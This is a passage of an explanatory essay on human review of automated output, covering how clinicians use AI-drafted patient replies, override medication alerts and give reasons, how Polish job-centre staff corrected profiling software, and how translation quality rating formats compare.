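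Accepting a draft is also easier than correcting it, which gives a doctor who is running late good reason to settle for a reply that is only adequate. Sending a draft takes a few clicks, but correcting one means finding the fault, working out what to say and fitting it into text that someone else has organised. In Groningen, doctors who started from a draft and kept little of it spent a median of 100 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank reply. Dartmouth researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians also concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

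Human review can work well when the reviewer knows what the text should contain. *For the record* cites research in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors can compare such a note with what they remember saying, but they have nothing to compare a drafted reply with unless they have already formed a view of how to answer.

The software could ask for that view before showing the draft. For example, it might ask how soon the patient needs to be seen, then display the doctor's answer next to the text. If the doctor answered "today" and the draft advised rest and fluids, the mismatch would be hard to overlook. This would take extra time on every message, and none of these experiments tested it.

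### How often doctors use drafts, and what they save

In real clinics, doctors ignore most drafts. Four field studies measured how often clinicians used the drafts or how they affected clinicians' time. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* covers an early trial at Stanford, and *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* covers one at UC San Diego. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyses the use of drafts at a large health system in New York. The fourth is the study from Groningen.

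| Place | Clinicians | How often they used drafts | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 162 | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| UC San Diego | 122 | Not reported | More time reading, no change in replying |
| New York | 75 | 19.4% | About 7% faster replies when they used a draft |
| Groningen | 100 | 58% | No significant difference |

The Groningen figure is less of an exception than it looks. Doctors there started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, but only 227 of those, about a quarter of all replies, had a match of more than 10% with the draft on the study's main measure. That measure may undercount how often doctors kept the draft's wording. On a second measure, even the replies below the cut-off shared a median of 58% of the draft's words.

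Use of the drafts also varied between specialties. Oncologists in Groningen started from the draft for 21% of their replies and neurologists for 95%. The model had the same instructions for every specialty, and these may have suited some kinds of question better than others.

The Groningen figures also show why faster writing barely shortened the whole task. Doctors who kept a good part of the draft wrote for a median of 74 seconds, 14 fewer than those who started from a blank reply. But they took 53 seconds to start writing, rather than 34, presumably because they were reading the draft. The total came to 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without it. The doctors chose which drafts to use and probably picked the good ones, so the drafts they rejected might have saved even less time.

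In New York, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that starting from a draft saved about 20 seconds. It also quotes the researchers' estimate that reading both the draft and the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone.

Reading unused drafts could easily cancel the time that drafts save. As a rough calculation, suppose 100 messages arrive and staff reply to 20 of them, starting four of the replies from a draft. Those four drafts save 80 seconds in total. If a message takes 10 seconds to read, each draft adds about 13.5 seconds of reading, so staff who read six unused drafts would lose the time they had gained. The researchers couldn't tell how often staff read unused drafts. They suggest writing drafts only for the kinds of message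 where staff are likely to want one.

Clinicians at Stanford reported a lower task load and less emotional exhaustion with AI drafts, even though they worked no faster. Editing may be less tiring than writing. That is good for doctors, but it doesn't show that they check the drafts well, because skimming is also less tiring than writing.

Most of these studies used GPT-4, and newer models write better drafts. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Drafts from Epic, which makes medical record software, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, which used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to spend less effort editing them, though the researchers didn't measure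 editing time or establish that the drafts were safe. Doctors would probably use drafts like these more often. They would also see fewer errors, which could make them less likely to notice the remaining ones.

### What an edit records

Unlike a refusal, an edit shows what the reviewer wanted instead. In an example from Groningen, a patient wrote about a stool test after a norovirus infection. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The doctor changed this to four weeks, added some sympathy, and explained what would happen if the result was high, which the draft had left out. The edit also got the patient a usable answer straight away.

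Developers can collect thousands of such corrections without asking anyone to fill in a feedback form, and use them to improve instructions or train a model. But counting changed words is a poor way to summarise them. Changing "three weeks" to "four weeks" alters one word, while adding a friendly opening can add a dozen. Correcting the medicine's name in Biro and colleagues' experiment might alter a single letter. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* similarly criticises research that gives each note an overall similarity score, because the score doesn't show which content changed. It instead compares AI-drafted notes with the final versions and sorts the edits by type.

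The amount of editing also depends on the doctor. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examines notes that software drafted from conversations between doctors and patients. The median note had 9% of its words changed, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this variation, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed far more than family doctors, and personal style may explain some of the rest. If a developer treated every edit as the correction of a mistake, many of the supposed mistakes would just be differences from what a few heavy editors prefer.

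Doctors left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged. A hospital would need to plant errors to find out how closely doctors read the notes they leave unchanged, as it would with plain approve-or-refuse prompts.

### Editing, instructing and adjusting

A reviewer can change a draft by typing into the text, or by writing an instruction, such as "make this shorter", and having the model produce a new version. The software can also offer labelled controls, such as a slider for formality. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) ran an experiment comparing written instructions with labelled controls.

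DimSteer is a writing program that works out which sliders to offer for each text. It has a small language model write 30 versions of the text and records the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for each one. It then finds up to three directions in which those numbers vary most. A second model compares the versions at either end of each direction and gives the difference a name, such as "Directness". When the user moves the sliders, the program changes the first model's activity while it writes a new version:

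h′ = h + ‖h‖ × (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)

Here h is the original activity and ‖h‖ is its size. Each v is one of the directions, scaled to a length of 1, and each α is the position of a slider, from −1.5 to 1.5. When every slider is at 0, the text doesn't change.

Sixteen people revised five short texts with sliders and the same five with written instructions. Four of the texts, including a message to colleagues about a system crash, were the same for everyone, and each person chose the fifth.

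| | Written instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Effort, out of 7 (median) | 6 | 2 |
| Success in their own view, out of 7 (median) | 6 | 6 |
| Felt more in control with this method | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would rather use it for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

The sliders took much less effort, but people didn't generally prefer them. Those who preferred instructions liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted. The full program also accepts instructions, but participants in the slider condition could use only the sliders, and several people asked for both.

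The sliders also gave participants ideas for changes. All 16 agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes in writing. One person had struggled to describe an uncomfortable feeling they wanted in a passage about a storm, then recognised it in a slider called "Dissonance". Similarly, the voters chose energy policy from a list but rarely named it unprompted. In both cases, people may have come to want something only after they saw it offered.

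The experiment used sixteen people and five short texts, which is a small basis for any general claim. Each person's average time with the sliders was between 3.0 and 3.5 minutes, which is surprisingly uniform for a task people could end whenever they were satisfied. The experiment compared sliders the program had discovered with no sliders, so sliders chosen by a designer might have done as well. It also left out the most common method, editing the text directly.

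It was also an experiment about style, while the worst errors in the medical drafts were about substance. The reply about the child with ketoacidosis shows how the methods differ:

| Method | What the doctor does | What the log records | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Replaces the advice with "Take him to the emergency department now" | The exact words before and after | Other faults stay in the text |
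| Instruction | Writes "This could be ketoacidosis, send him to hospital" | The request and its reason | The new draft may change other things, so the doctor has to read it all again |
| Labelled control | Moves a slider from "routine" to "urgent" | A label and a number | The reply may sound urgent and still recommend rest and fluids |

A direct edit suits this case best, because the doctor knows what the patient must do and can make sure the reply includes it. An instruction is handier for a change to the whole text, and it may convey the doctor's reasoning better than an edit does. A slider is the weakest option for correcting facts. DimSteer's participants weren't sure that each slider changed only what its label described, and 13 of the 16 used a view that highlighted the differences between versions. That view would be just as useful to a doctor who had asked for a rewrite.

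Labels could still help with substance if a designer chose them for that purpose. If a required field were "how soon the patient should be seen," the software would receive the answer as a fact to include in the reply rather than a tone to adopt.

### Confirming an action or changing its details

Developers of AI agents face a similar choice. An agent's action usually has parameters, the values that determine what it does, such as the recipient of an email. Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents, offers one way to confirm an action and another that allows changes to its parameters.

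User confirmation is a plain approval request. With the other option, return of control, Bedrock sends the proposed action and its parameters to the developer's application, which can show them to the user, accept changes, carry out the action and report the result to the agent.

For the expenses report, return of control could let the reviewer shorten the link's life from 14 days to seven before the application sends the email. The developer has to build the screen for this change, and the application should report the new value to the agent. Otherwise the agent might later write to the auditor that the link lasts 14 days.

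The reviewer can change only what the application shows. If the attachment is a single parameter containing a file name, the reviewer can replace the file but can't remove a payroll sheet from it. If the developer listed each sheet as a separate item, the reviewer could see the payroll sheet and remove it.

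## Medication alerts that ask for a reason

An edit shows what a doctor changed in a draft, but not why. Prescribing software often asks for the reason when a doctor rejects its advice, and researchers have data on the answers going back to 2000. The process usually goes like this:

1. A clinician orders a drug, and the software checks it against the patient's record, such as other drugs, allergies and kidney function.
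2. If the software finds a possible problem, it shows an alert.
3. The clinician accepts the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or overrides it and keeps the order.
4. After an override, many systems ask for a reason, from a list, in free text or both. Some let the clinician skip it.

Medication alerts reverse the usual roles in an approval request, because the prescriber proposes a prescription and the software warns against it. The prescriber still makes the final decision. Overriding the warning is right if it is a false alarm, but otherwise lets a harmful prescription through.

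### How often clinicians override, and how often they should

In a year of data from ten US health care organisations, clinicians overrode 91% of 3.1 million drug interaction alerts, according to *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of various kinds of alert and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In two Saudi hospitals, the override rate was 95% across 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The software there raised 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

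These rates include many appropriate overrides, so they don't show that clinicians are careless. In many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors checked overrides against patients' charts and clinical guidelines. Depending on the study, they judged 63% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, 44% to 89% of dose overrides, and 0% to 95% of drug interaction overrides.

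*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes frequent overrides that were mostly justified. Prescribers initially accepted only 11.8% of alerts about very severe interactions, but pharmacists then made a recommendation in 3.2% of cases. One alert appeared whenever a patient had prescriptions for two blood thinners within 14 days, even if the prescriptions didn't overlap.

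*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found the opposite for alerts about kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of them, fewer than in Wright and colleagues' study, but reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. If that sample was typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 55 of every 100 alerts and accepted 22. Even if all 22 were correct warnings, doctors would have missed about 55 of 77 correct warnings, a miss rate of about 72%.

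Whether an override counts as appropriate also depends on the reviewers' criteria. Poly and colleagues list two studies led by the same researcher, Nanji, that cover overlapping years. Reviewers judged 12% of interaction overrides appropriate in one study and 62% in the other. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, but that doesn't show which criteria were right.

Wright and colleagues cite evidence that patients rarely come to harm when prescribers override even the most serious alerts. Poly and colleagues' review includes five studies that looked for harm, and it lists an increase in adverse events from inappropriate overrides for all five. These findings are compatible, since harm can be rare overall but more common after an inappropriate override.

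### What clinicians give as a reason

Wright and colleagues describe four purposes for asking clinicians for a reason: documenting that they knew about the risk, informing a pharmacist, making them think again, and helping the hospital improve its alerts. A single list of reasons has to serve all four purposes, and hospitals don't agree on what belongs in it.

The ten organisations offered 177 different reasons between them, and individual sites offered between 3 and 100. Half of the 177 reasons, such as "Patient is NOT Pregnant" and "Barrett's Esophagus", had nothing to do with drug interactions, often because the site used one list for every kind of alert. Clinicians chose these irrelevant reasons 84,911 times, or 4.2% of the times they gave a reason.

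That 4.2% is probably the minimum share of inaccurate answers, because a random click that lands on a relevant reason looks the same as a considered choice. Some clinicians may pick whichever option is at the top. Wright and colleagues couldn't measure this because they had no data on how the lists looked on the screen.

Two smaller studies also report the reasons clinicians chose for overriding interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 496 overrides in primary care, and *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers 6,551 at a tertiary hospital, which treats complex cases.

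| Reason | Ten US sites | Primary care | Tertiary hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 39.6% | 43.9% | 33.0% |
| Dose adjusted, or will adjust it | 5.1% | 16.9% | 27.1% |
| Patient has tolerated it before | 5.9% | 15.7% | 25.7% |
| Not clinically significant, or benefit outweighs risk | 38.7% | under 4% | under 1% |
| "Other" or free text | 0.4% | 19.7% | 0.6% |
| No reason given | left out | not reported | 13% |

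The "under" figures are what remains after subtracting the reasons each study reports. The fourth row shows how much a list may affect the answers. At the ten US sites, more than a third of the reasons were that the interaction didn't matter or was worth the risk. Almost nobody at the tertiary hospital gave those reasons, quite possibly because its list didn't offer them. The US column is also distorted, because one site with 16 options supplied two thirds of the reasons.

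Clinicians in the primary care study rarely explained their choice when they selected "Other", the vaguest option. They chose it for 98 overrides and added an explanation for 18 of them. The remaining 80 records show only that the clinician disagreed with the alert, which was already clear from the override.

"Will monitor" is more specific but hard to rely on, because it is a promise. At nearly all of the ten US sites, choosing it didn't order a blood test or a heart trace, so the clinician had to remember to order one separately. Some clinicians chose "Defer to pharmacist", but the software didn't necessarily tell the pharmacist. An agent's reviewer could make the same mistake by approving the email to the auditor with the reason "payroll sheet will be removed", because the sheet still goes out if the software only logs the reason.

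Clinicians can also give a reasonable-sounding reason for a bad decision. In the primary care study, 380 of the 496 overrides came with one of the first three reasons in the table. Reviewers judged 158 overrides inappropriate. Even if all 116 other overrides were inappropriate, at least 42 of the inappropriate overrides came with one of those three reasons. Some of these clinicians may have intended to monitor a combination that the reviewers thought nobody should prescribe, so the study doesn't show how often the stated reasons were false.

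### What comments add to the list

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Its override list offered four plans, such as repeating the measurement or reviewing the chart, plus "Other". Clinicians chose one of the four plans for 661 of 742 overrides (89%).

In the 98 comments, clinicians commonly wrote that another doctor was responsible, that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, that they disagreed with the recommendation, or that the alert disrupted their work. None of these reasons was on the list. A hospital that counted only the listed reasons would conclude that most clinicians were planning to follow up, and could miss that some thought the advice was wrong.

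Wright and colleagues didn't collect comments because their earlier work had found that free-text entries often contained private health information and sometimes passwords. They also cite studies in which clinicians who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters to get past the screen. Even genuine reasons may not help the next reader. In *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) report that pharmacists who review the orders frequently find override reasons ambiguous.

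### Whether requiring a reason changes the decision

Two of the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied required a reason for every override. Clinicians at those two sites overrode 93% and 90% of alerts, compared with a combined rate of about 90% at the eight sites where reasons were optional. The sites had different software, patients and alerts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the requirement, but it gives no sign that having to pick a reason from a list makes clinicians accept many more alerts.

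Requiring a reason does get clinicians to enter one. Where reasons were optional, clinicians gave one for 37% of overrides, though the rate varied from 8% to 82% between sites. The sites with the lowest and highest rates both offered just three options, so a short list doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

Two randomised trials of antibiotic prescribing give better evidence on decisions. They tested an alert for coughs, colds and similar infections that antibiotics usually don't help. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for the larger trial, describes how the alert summarised the guideline and asked doctors who still wanted to prescribe an antibiotic to type a reason in their own words. The reason went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor typed nothing, the record would show "No justification for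 prescribing antibiotics was given". Doctors could cancel the antibiotic without giving a reason.

The pilot trial found no significant effect (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference), but its 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so it could have missed a large effect in either direction. In the larger trial, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the alert than without it (interval 2.9 to 9.1). Both results appear in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of ways to influence doctors' decisions.

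The larger trial suggests that asking for a reason can change behaviour, but doctors also saw a guideline summary and knew colleagues could see their reasons, either of which could explain some or all of the effect. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the software in the pilot also suppressed the alert for patients with certain chronic conditions that the guidelines exempt. That would have spared doctors many of the false alarms that make other alerts easy to dismiss.

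Overrides can fall even when clinicians don't agree with the alerts more often. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that many physicians who dropped an order after an alert later placed it again. The researchers therefore counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A coding agent's log could be misleading in a similar way if a developer refuses a command and then runs it by hand.

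### When only disagreement needs a reason

If only disagreement requires a reason, agreeing takes less effort. Suppose a reviewer in the finance department can approve a request with one click but has to type an explanation to refuse it, which takes 30 seconds. A reviewer with doubts about five requests a day would spend two and a half minutes explaining the refusals, but could approve all five without explaining anything. Refusing also creates a written reason that a manager can question, which approving does not.

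Poland's job centres used a rule like this. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 questions, and the group affected what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but they had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report early ministry figures showing that staff changed the group in 0.58% of cases. About half of the staff (49.3%) had done so at least once, so many knew how. They say one reason for the low rate was the written justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also mentions a lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

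It seems unlikely that staff left the results alone only because they were right. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Workload surely mattered too. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each member of staff in this role, and in 2015 most of the interviews took four minutes or less. As far as these accounts show, no job centre tried the system without the written justification, so the effect of requiring it is unknown.

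The recorded rate may also understate how often staff disagreed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, find that staff worked around the software without openly correcting it. They could do this because they translated people's answers into the software's categories. For example, the list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one staff member recorded "too much competition" for some homeless people.

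Clinicians override about 90% of interaction alerts, while Polish staff changed fewer than 1% of results, although both systems asked for reasons only when people disagreed. The rest of the design helps explain the difference:

| | Drug interaction alerts | Antibiotic trials | Polish job centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Clinician | Clinician | Software |
| What agreeing takes | Changing or cancelling the order | Cancelling the antibiotic | Leaving the result alone |
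| What disagreeing takes | Often a choice from a list, sometimes nothing | A typed reason that colleagues can see | A typed reason that the ministry can inspect |
| Result | 91% of alerts overridden | Inappropriate prescribing down 7 points in the larger trial | 0.58% of results changed |

A clinician who agrees with an interaction alert may have to find another drug, which takes longer than disagreeing and choosing "will monitor" as the reason. The clinician also starts with their own plan, while the Polish staff started with the software's answer. Differences in how often the software was right must matter too, but these figures can't be used to separate their effect from that of the design.

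An agent's approval request is closer to the Polish system, because the agent has already proposed an action and approving it takes one click. A developer who wants to know why reviewers refuse might add a required comment to the "Refuse" button, but this could raise the miss rate. Making the comment optional is safer.

The antibiotic trials suggest requiring a reason for the riskier answer instead. The reviewer could block the payroll sheet with one click but would have to type a reason to send it. This would probably cause some extra false refusals, and a reviewer in a hurry might type "ok". Another option is to ask for a reason after a random tenth of all answers. Approving and refusing would then take equal effort, and a reviewer with 40 requests a day would write about four comments. None of these studies tested this option.

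### Fewer interruptions

Wright and colleagues recommend interrupting clinicians only for serious interactions. For example, the antibiotic clarithromycin and the cholesterol drug simvastatin taken together can cause muscle breakdown and kidney injury, so that alert should stop the clinician. Calcium may reduce the absorption of the thyroid drug levothyroxine if the patient takes them too close together, so a note on the screen might be enough. Wright and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Paterno and colleagues, which found that clinicians complied with alerts more often when hospitals sorted them by severity.

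Alerts can also use more information about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes affect how they process some common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of them. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so clinicians as a group didn't show the steady rise in overrides that the experiments on habituation to computer warnings might suggest.

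Most of those overrides involved patients whose records already showed such painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for these patients and only about 4% of the rest. They may have reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug, which the software could have checked. Earlier tolerance doesn't guarantee safety, so the software should probably show this history to the clinician instead of suppressing the alert.

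### Alerts from machine learning

Most medication alerts follow fixed rules, such as warning whenever a patient is taking two particular drugs. MedGuard instead uses machine learning to look for prescriptions that don't fit the patient's recorded diagnoses. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, it flagged 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, or about 10,000, and clinicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts. A similar system, MedAware, flagged 0.4% of prescriptions on a hospital ward, and clinicians accepted 43% of the alerts.

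These acceptance rates are much higher than the 9% in Wright and colleagues' data, but the comparison is unfair because clinicians could accept MedGuard's advice by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which is much easier than changing a patient's treatment. The MedGuard study also had no comparison group, and a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the alerts were right.

Other systems aim to remove false alarms about allergies. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a clinical review, describes a prototype called HELIOT that combines free-text descriptions of past reactions with data on what each medicine contains. It made fewer errors than ordinary rules in a test, but the patients were synthetic.

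The review also considers letting such software change the allergy record. For example, it might suggest downgrading a penicillin allergy after the patient has taken amoxicillin, a related drug, without a reaction. Override reasons could serve as evidence, since clinicians often choose "patient has tolerated it before". But some clinicians may pick that option just to close the alert, and relying on it could then help remove a real allergy from the record. Before relying on the reason, the software would need to find the earlier prescription and check what happened.

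## Translation quality ratings: one overall score or marked errors

Override reasons are hard to compare across hospitals because each hospital has its own list, alerts and patients. Machine translation allows cleaner comparisons, since researchers can have people judge the same translations in several formats.

Much of this work comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a yearly competition. Teams enter systems that all translate the same texts, and reviewers judge the translations to rank the systems. WMT has changed its question to reviewers several times. It started in 2006 with five-point scores for accuracy and fluency, had reviewers rank translations against each other from 2008, and switched to a score from 0 to 100 in 2017.

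### One sentence in three formats

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben". The verb is wrong because "eingegeben" means "put in", while the speaker means "gone into".

In direct assessment, the reviewer scores the translation from 0 to 100, but the score doesn't show what is wrong with the translation. Some reviewers are stricter than others, so WMT has often adjusted each score for the reviewer's average and spread.

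In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the reviewer highlights each error and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Unlike the attribute scores used to train language models, each label belongs to particular words. A formula then turns the errors into a score, where 0 is perfect. The version in Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, uses these weights:

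| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark, such as a matter of taste | 0 |

Suppose a reviewer marks the verb as a major mistranslation and the lower-case "ich" at the start as a minor spelling error. The score is 5 + 1 = 6. But the wrong verb takes the auxiliary "habe", while the correct verb takes "bin". A reviewer who also marks the auxiliary as a major error would get 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 for the same translation.

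Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. The weight therefore doesn't measure how much harm an error does.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two approaches. The reviewer marks errors as major or minor, without categories, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100. For the burrata sentence, one reviewer marked both "habe" and "eingegeben" and gave a score of 70. WMT uses the 70 for its ranking, so marking the same mistake twice doesn't automatically double the penalty. Using the reviewer's own score also avoids penalizing a text for being longer. Under the MQM formula, a text with two major errors loses 10 points, and the same text repeated twice loses 20, although the quality hasn't changed.

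### How expert reviewers reordered the systems

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators use MQM to judge translations from WMT's 2020 competition again. The translations covered 1,418 segments (roughly sentences) from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. For each language pair, the researchers chose ten sets of translations. People had written three of the German sets and two of the English sets. Six professionals worked on each language pair with the whole document in view, and three of them judged each segment.

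The new ranking was very different. For Chinese to English, WMT's reviewers had ranked the system DiDi_NLP second of the nine translations they scored and a professional human translation last. The MQM reviewers ranked that human translation above every machine and DiDi_NLP second to last among the machines. For English to German, a third human translation rose from last of ten to third. Linguists had produced it by rewording an existing translation as much as possible, and the researchers suspect that less expert reviewers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

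In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system matched human translators on Chinese-to-English news, after direct assessment found no significant difference between it and a professional translator. But under MQM, every human translation scored better than every machine translation. The best human translation into German averaged 0.75 error points per segment, compared with 2.02 for the best machine translation. In German, machines lost about four times as many points as people for mistranslation, but fewer for adding things that weren't in the original.

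These results describe the systems of 2020. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that in WMT's later MQM rankings, human translations came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but the four in 2024 came second, sixth, eighth and ninth. The format was still MQM, so a change of format can't explain the fall.

### Expertise or format

WMT's original reviewers and the MQM reviewers differed in expertise as well as format, so the reordering doesn't show that marking errors gives better rankings. Fortunately, Freitag and colleagues also collected plain scores from 0 to 6, some from crowd workers and some from a separate group of professional translators. The published rankings make it possible to count how many pairs of translations each method put in the same order as MQM:

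| Who judged, and how | English to German (45 pairs) | Chinese to English (36 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's reviewers, 0 to 100 | 29 | 18 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 41 | 19 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 | 35, with one tie |

Professionals who gave a single score from 0 to 6 produced almost the same ranking as professionals who marked every error (MQM). For Chinese to English, crowd workers using the same 0-to-6 scale agreed with MQM about as often as expected by chance. Expertise therefore seems to explain most of the difference between the crowd and MQM rankings for that language pair, while format explains very little.

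The German results are less clear-cut, with crowd workers doing well and WMT's reviewers, who were researchers and translators, doing much worse. One likely reason is that WMT collected fewer than half as many ratings as there were segments and judged different documents for different systems, so some systems may have had easier texts. For Chinese to English, WMT's reviewers also compared each translation with a human translation instead of the original text. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) likewise treats the choice of reviewers as one factor, along with how much context they see and how the human reference was made.

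Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM shows a larger gap between people and machines than the professionals' overall scores on a 0-to-6 scale do. But the two scales have different units. Relative to the gap between the best and worst machines, the Chinese-to-English gap between the lower-ranked human translation and the best machine was no wider with MQM (1.7 times) than with the overall scores (1.9 times).

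Format mattered more for individual segments, where the rank correlation between the professionals' plain scores and MQM was only about 0.5. No crowd workers marked errors in the experiment, so it can't show whether marking errors would have made them better judges.

### A cheaper way to mark errors

Kocmi and colleagues partly filled this gap by testing ESA on people without MQM training. They used 207 segments from WMT's 2023 English-to-German competition, each translated by 12 systems and a person. Bilingual speakers and translators used ESA, while a third group, with MQM experience, used MQM.

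The typical reviewer took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. The MQM experts also earned twice as much per hour, so ESA labour cost about a third as much per segment.

To test the rankings, the researchers treated WMT's own MQM results as correct. ESA put 74 of the 78 pairs of translations (94.9%) in the same order, and so did the researchers' repeat of MQM. The 0-to-100 scores from that year's competition matched less well, though they came from yet another group of people. When the researchers calculated ESA scores from the marked errors with an MQM-style formula, the ranking was worse than with the reviewers' own overall scores. They think marking errors helps mainly by making reviewers notice problems before they choose a number.

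### When reviewers mark different errors

Detailed formats create more opportunities to disagree. Two people can agree that a translation is poor but blame different words, or blame the same word and choose different categories. Kocmi and colleagues had their MQM reviewers repeat some of their work two months later, and also compared their marks with WMT's:

| Errors that matched | Same reviewer, two months later | Different reviewers |
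|---|---|---|
| Overlapping text | 29.3% | 50.2% |
| Overlapping text, same severity | 16.9% | 23.7% |
| Overlapping text, same category | 18.9% | 24.1% |
| Overlapping text, same severity and category | 11.6% | 10.0% |

WMT's reviewers marked about seven times as many errors, so their marks were more likely to overlap with any other reviewer's. This probably explains why reviewers seemed to agree more with WMT's reviewers than with themselves.

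Defenders of these formats can reply that rankings vary much less between reviewers than error counts do. The two groups of MQM reviewers marked an average of 0.53 and 3.37 errors per segment in the same translations, yet they ordered 74 of the 78 pairs of systems the same way. A strict group can mark far more errors than a lenient one and still produce the same ranking, as long as it is equally strict with every system.

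Averaging also reduces random error. Suppose one system is really 3 points better than another on a 100-point scale, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single segment, the better system will get the higher score about 54% of the time. Over 400 segments, its average will be higher about 98% of the time. In practice, Freitag and colleagues estimate that a ranking close to their full results (a rank correlation of 0.9) takes 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

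Averaging doesn't remove an error that reviewers share. If most of them undervalue free translations, hiring more reviewers will produce the same wrong ranking with greater confidence.

It also doesn't help someone who has to act on one translation. Kocmi and colleagues tested this by replacing a few words in some translations with random ones, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA reviewers gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but marked the nonsense only 56% of the time. For MQM reviewers, the figures were 78% and 76%. A company could use either format to reject damaged translations, but an editor who fixed only the marked passages would miss 44% of the planted errors under ESA and 24% under MQM. The MQM reviewers' greater experience may explain some of this difference.

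Kocmi and colleagues also conclude that ESA reviewers are more consistent than MQM reviewers, but the evidence is mixed. When the same people judged the same translations again, ESA scores had a higher ordinary correlation than MQM scores (0.40 against 0.19) but a lower rank correlation (0.15 against 0.21). All four correlations are too low to justify relying on one person's score for one segment.

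### Error marks prefilled by a model

Reviewers spend much of their time looking for errors, so software could mark the likely ones first. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this on the same 207 segments in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. GPT-4 marked errors in each translation, tending to mark too many. Professional translators then removed, changed or added marks and chose the overall score themselves.

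| | Without prefilled marks | With prefilled marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Agreement between reviewers' scores (rank correlation) | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Planted errors that reviewers marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged translations scored below the original | 86% | 76% |

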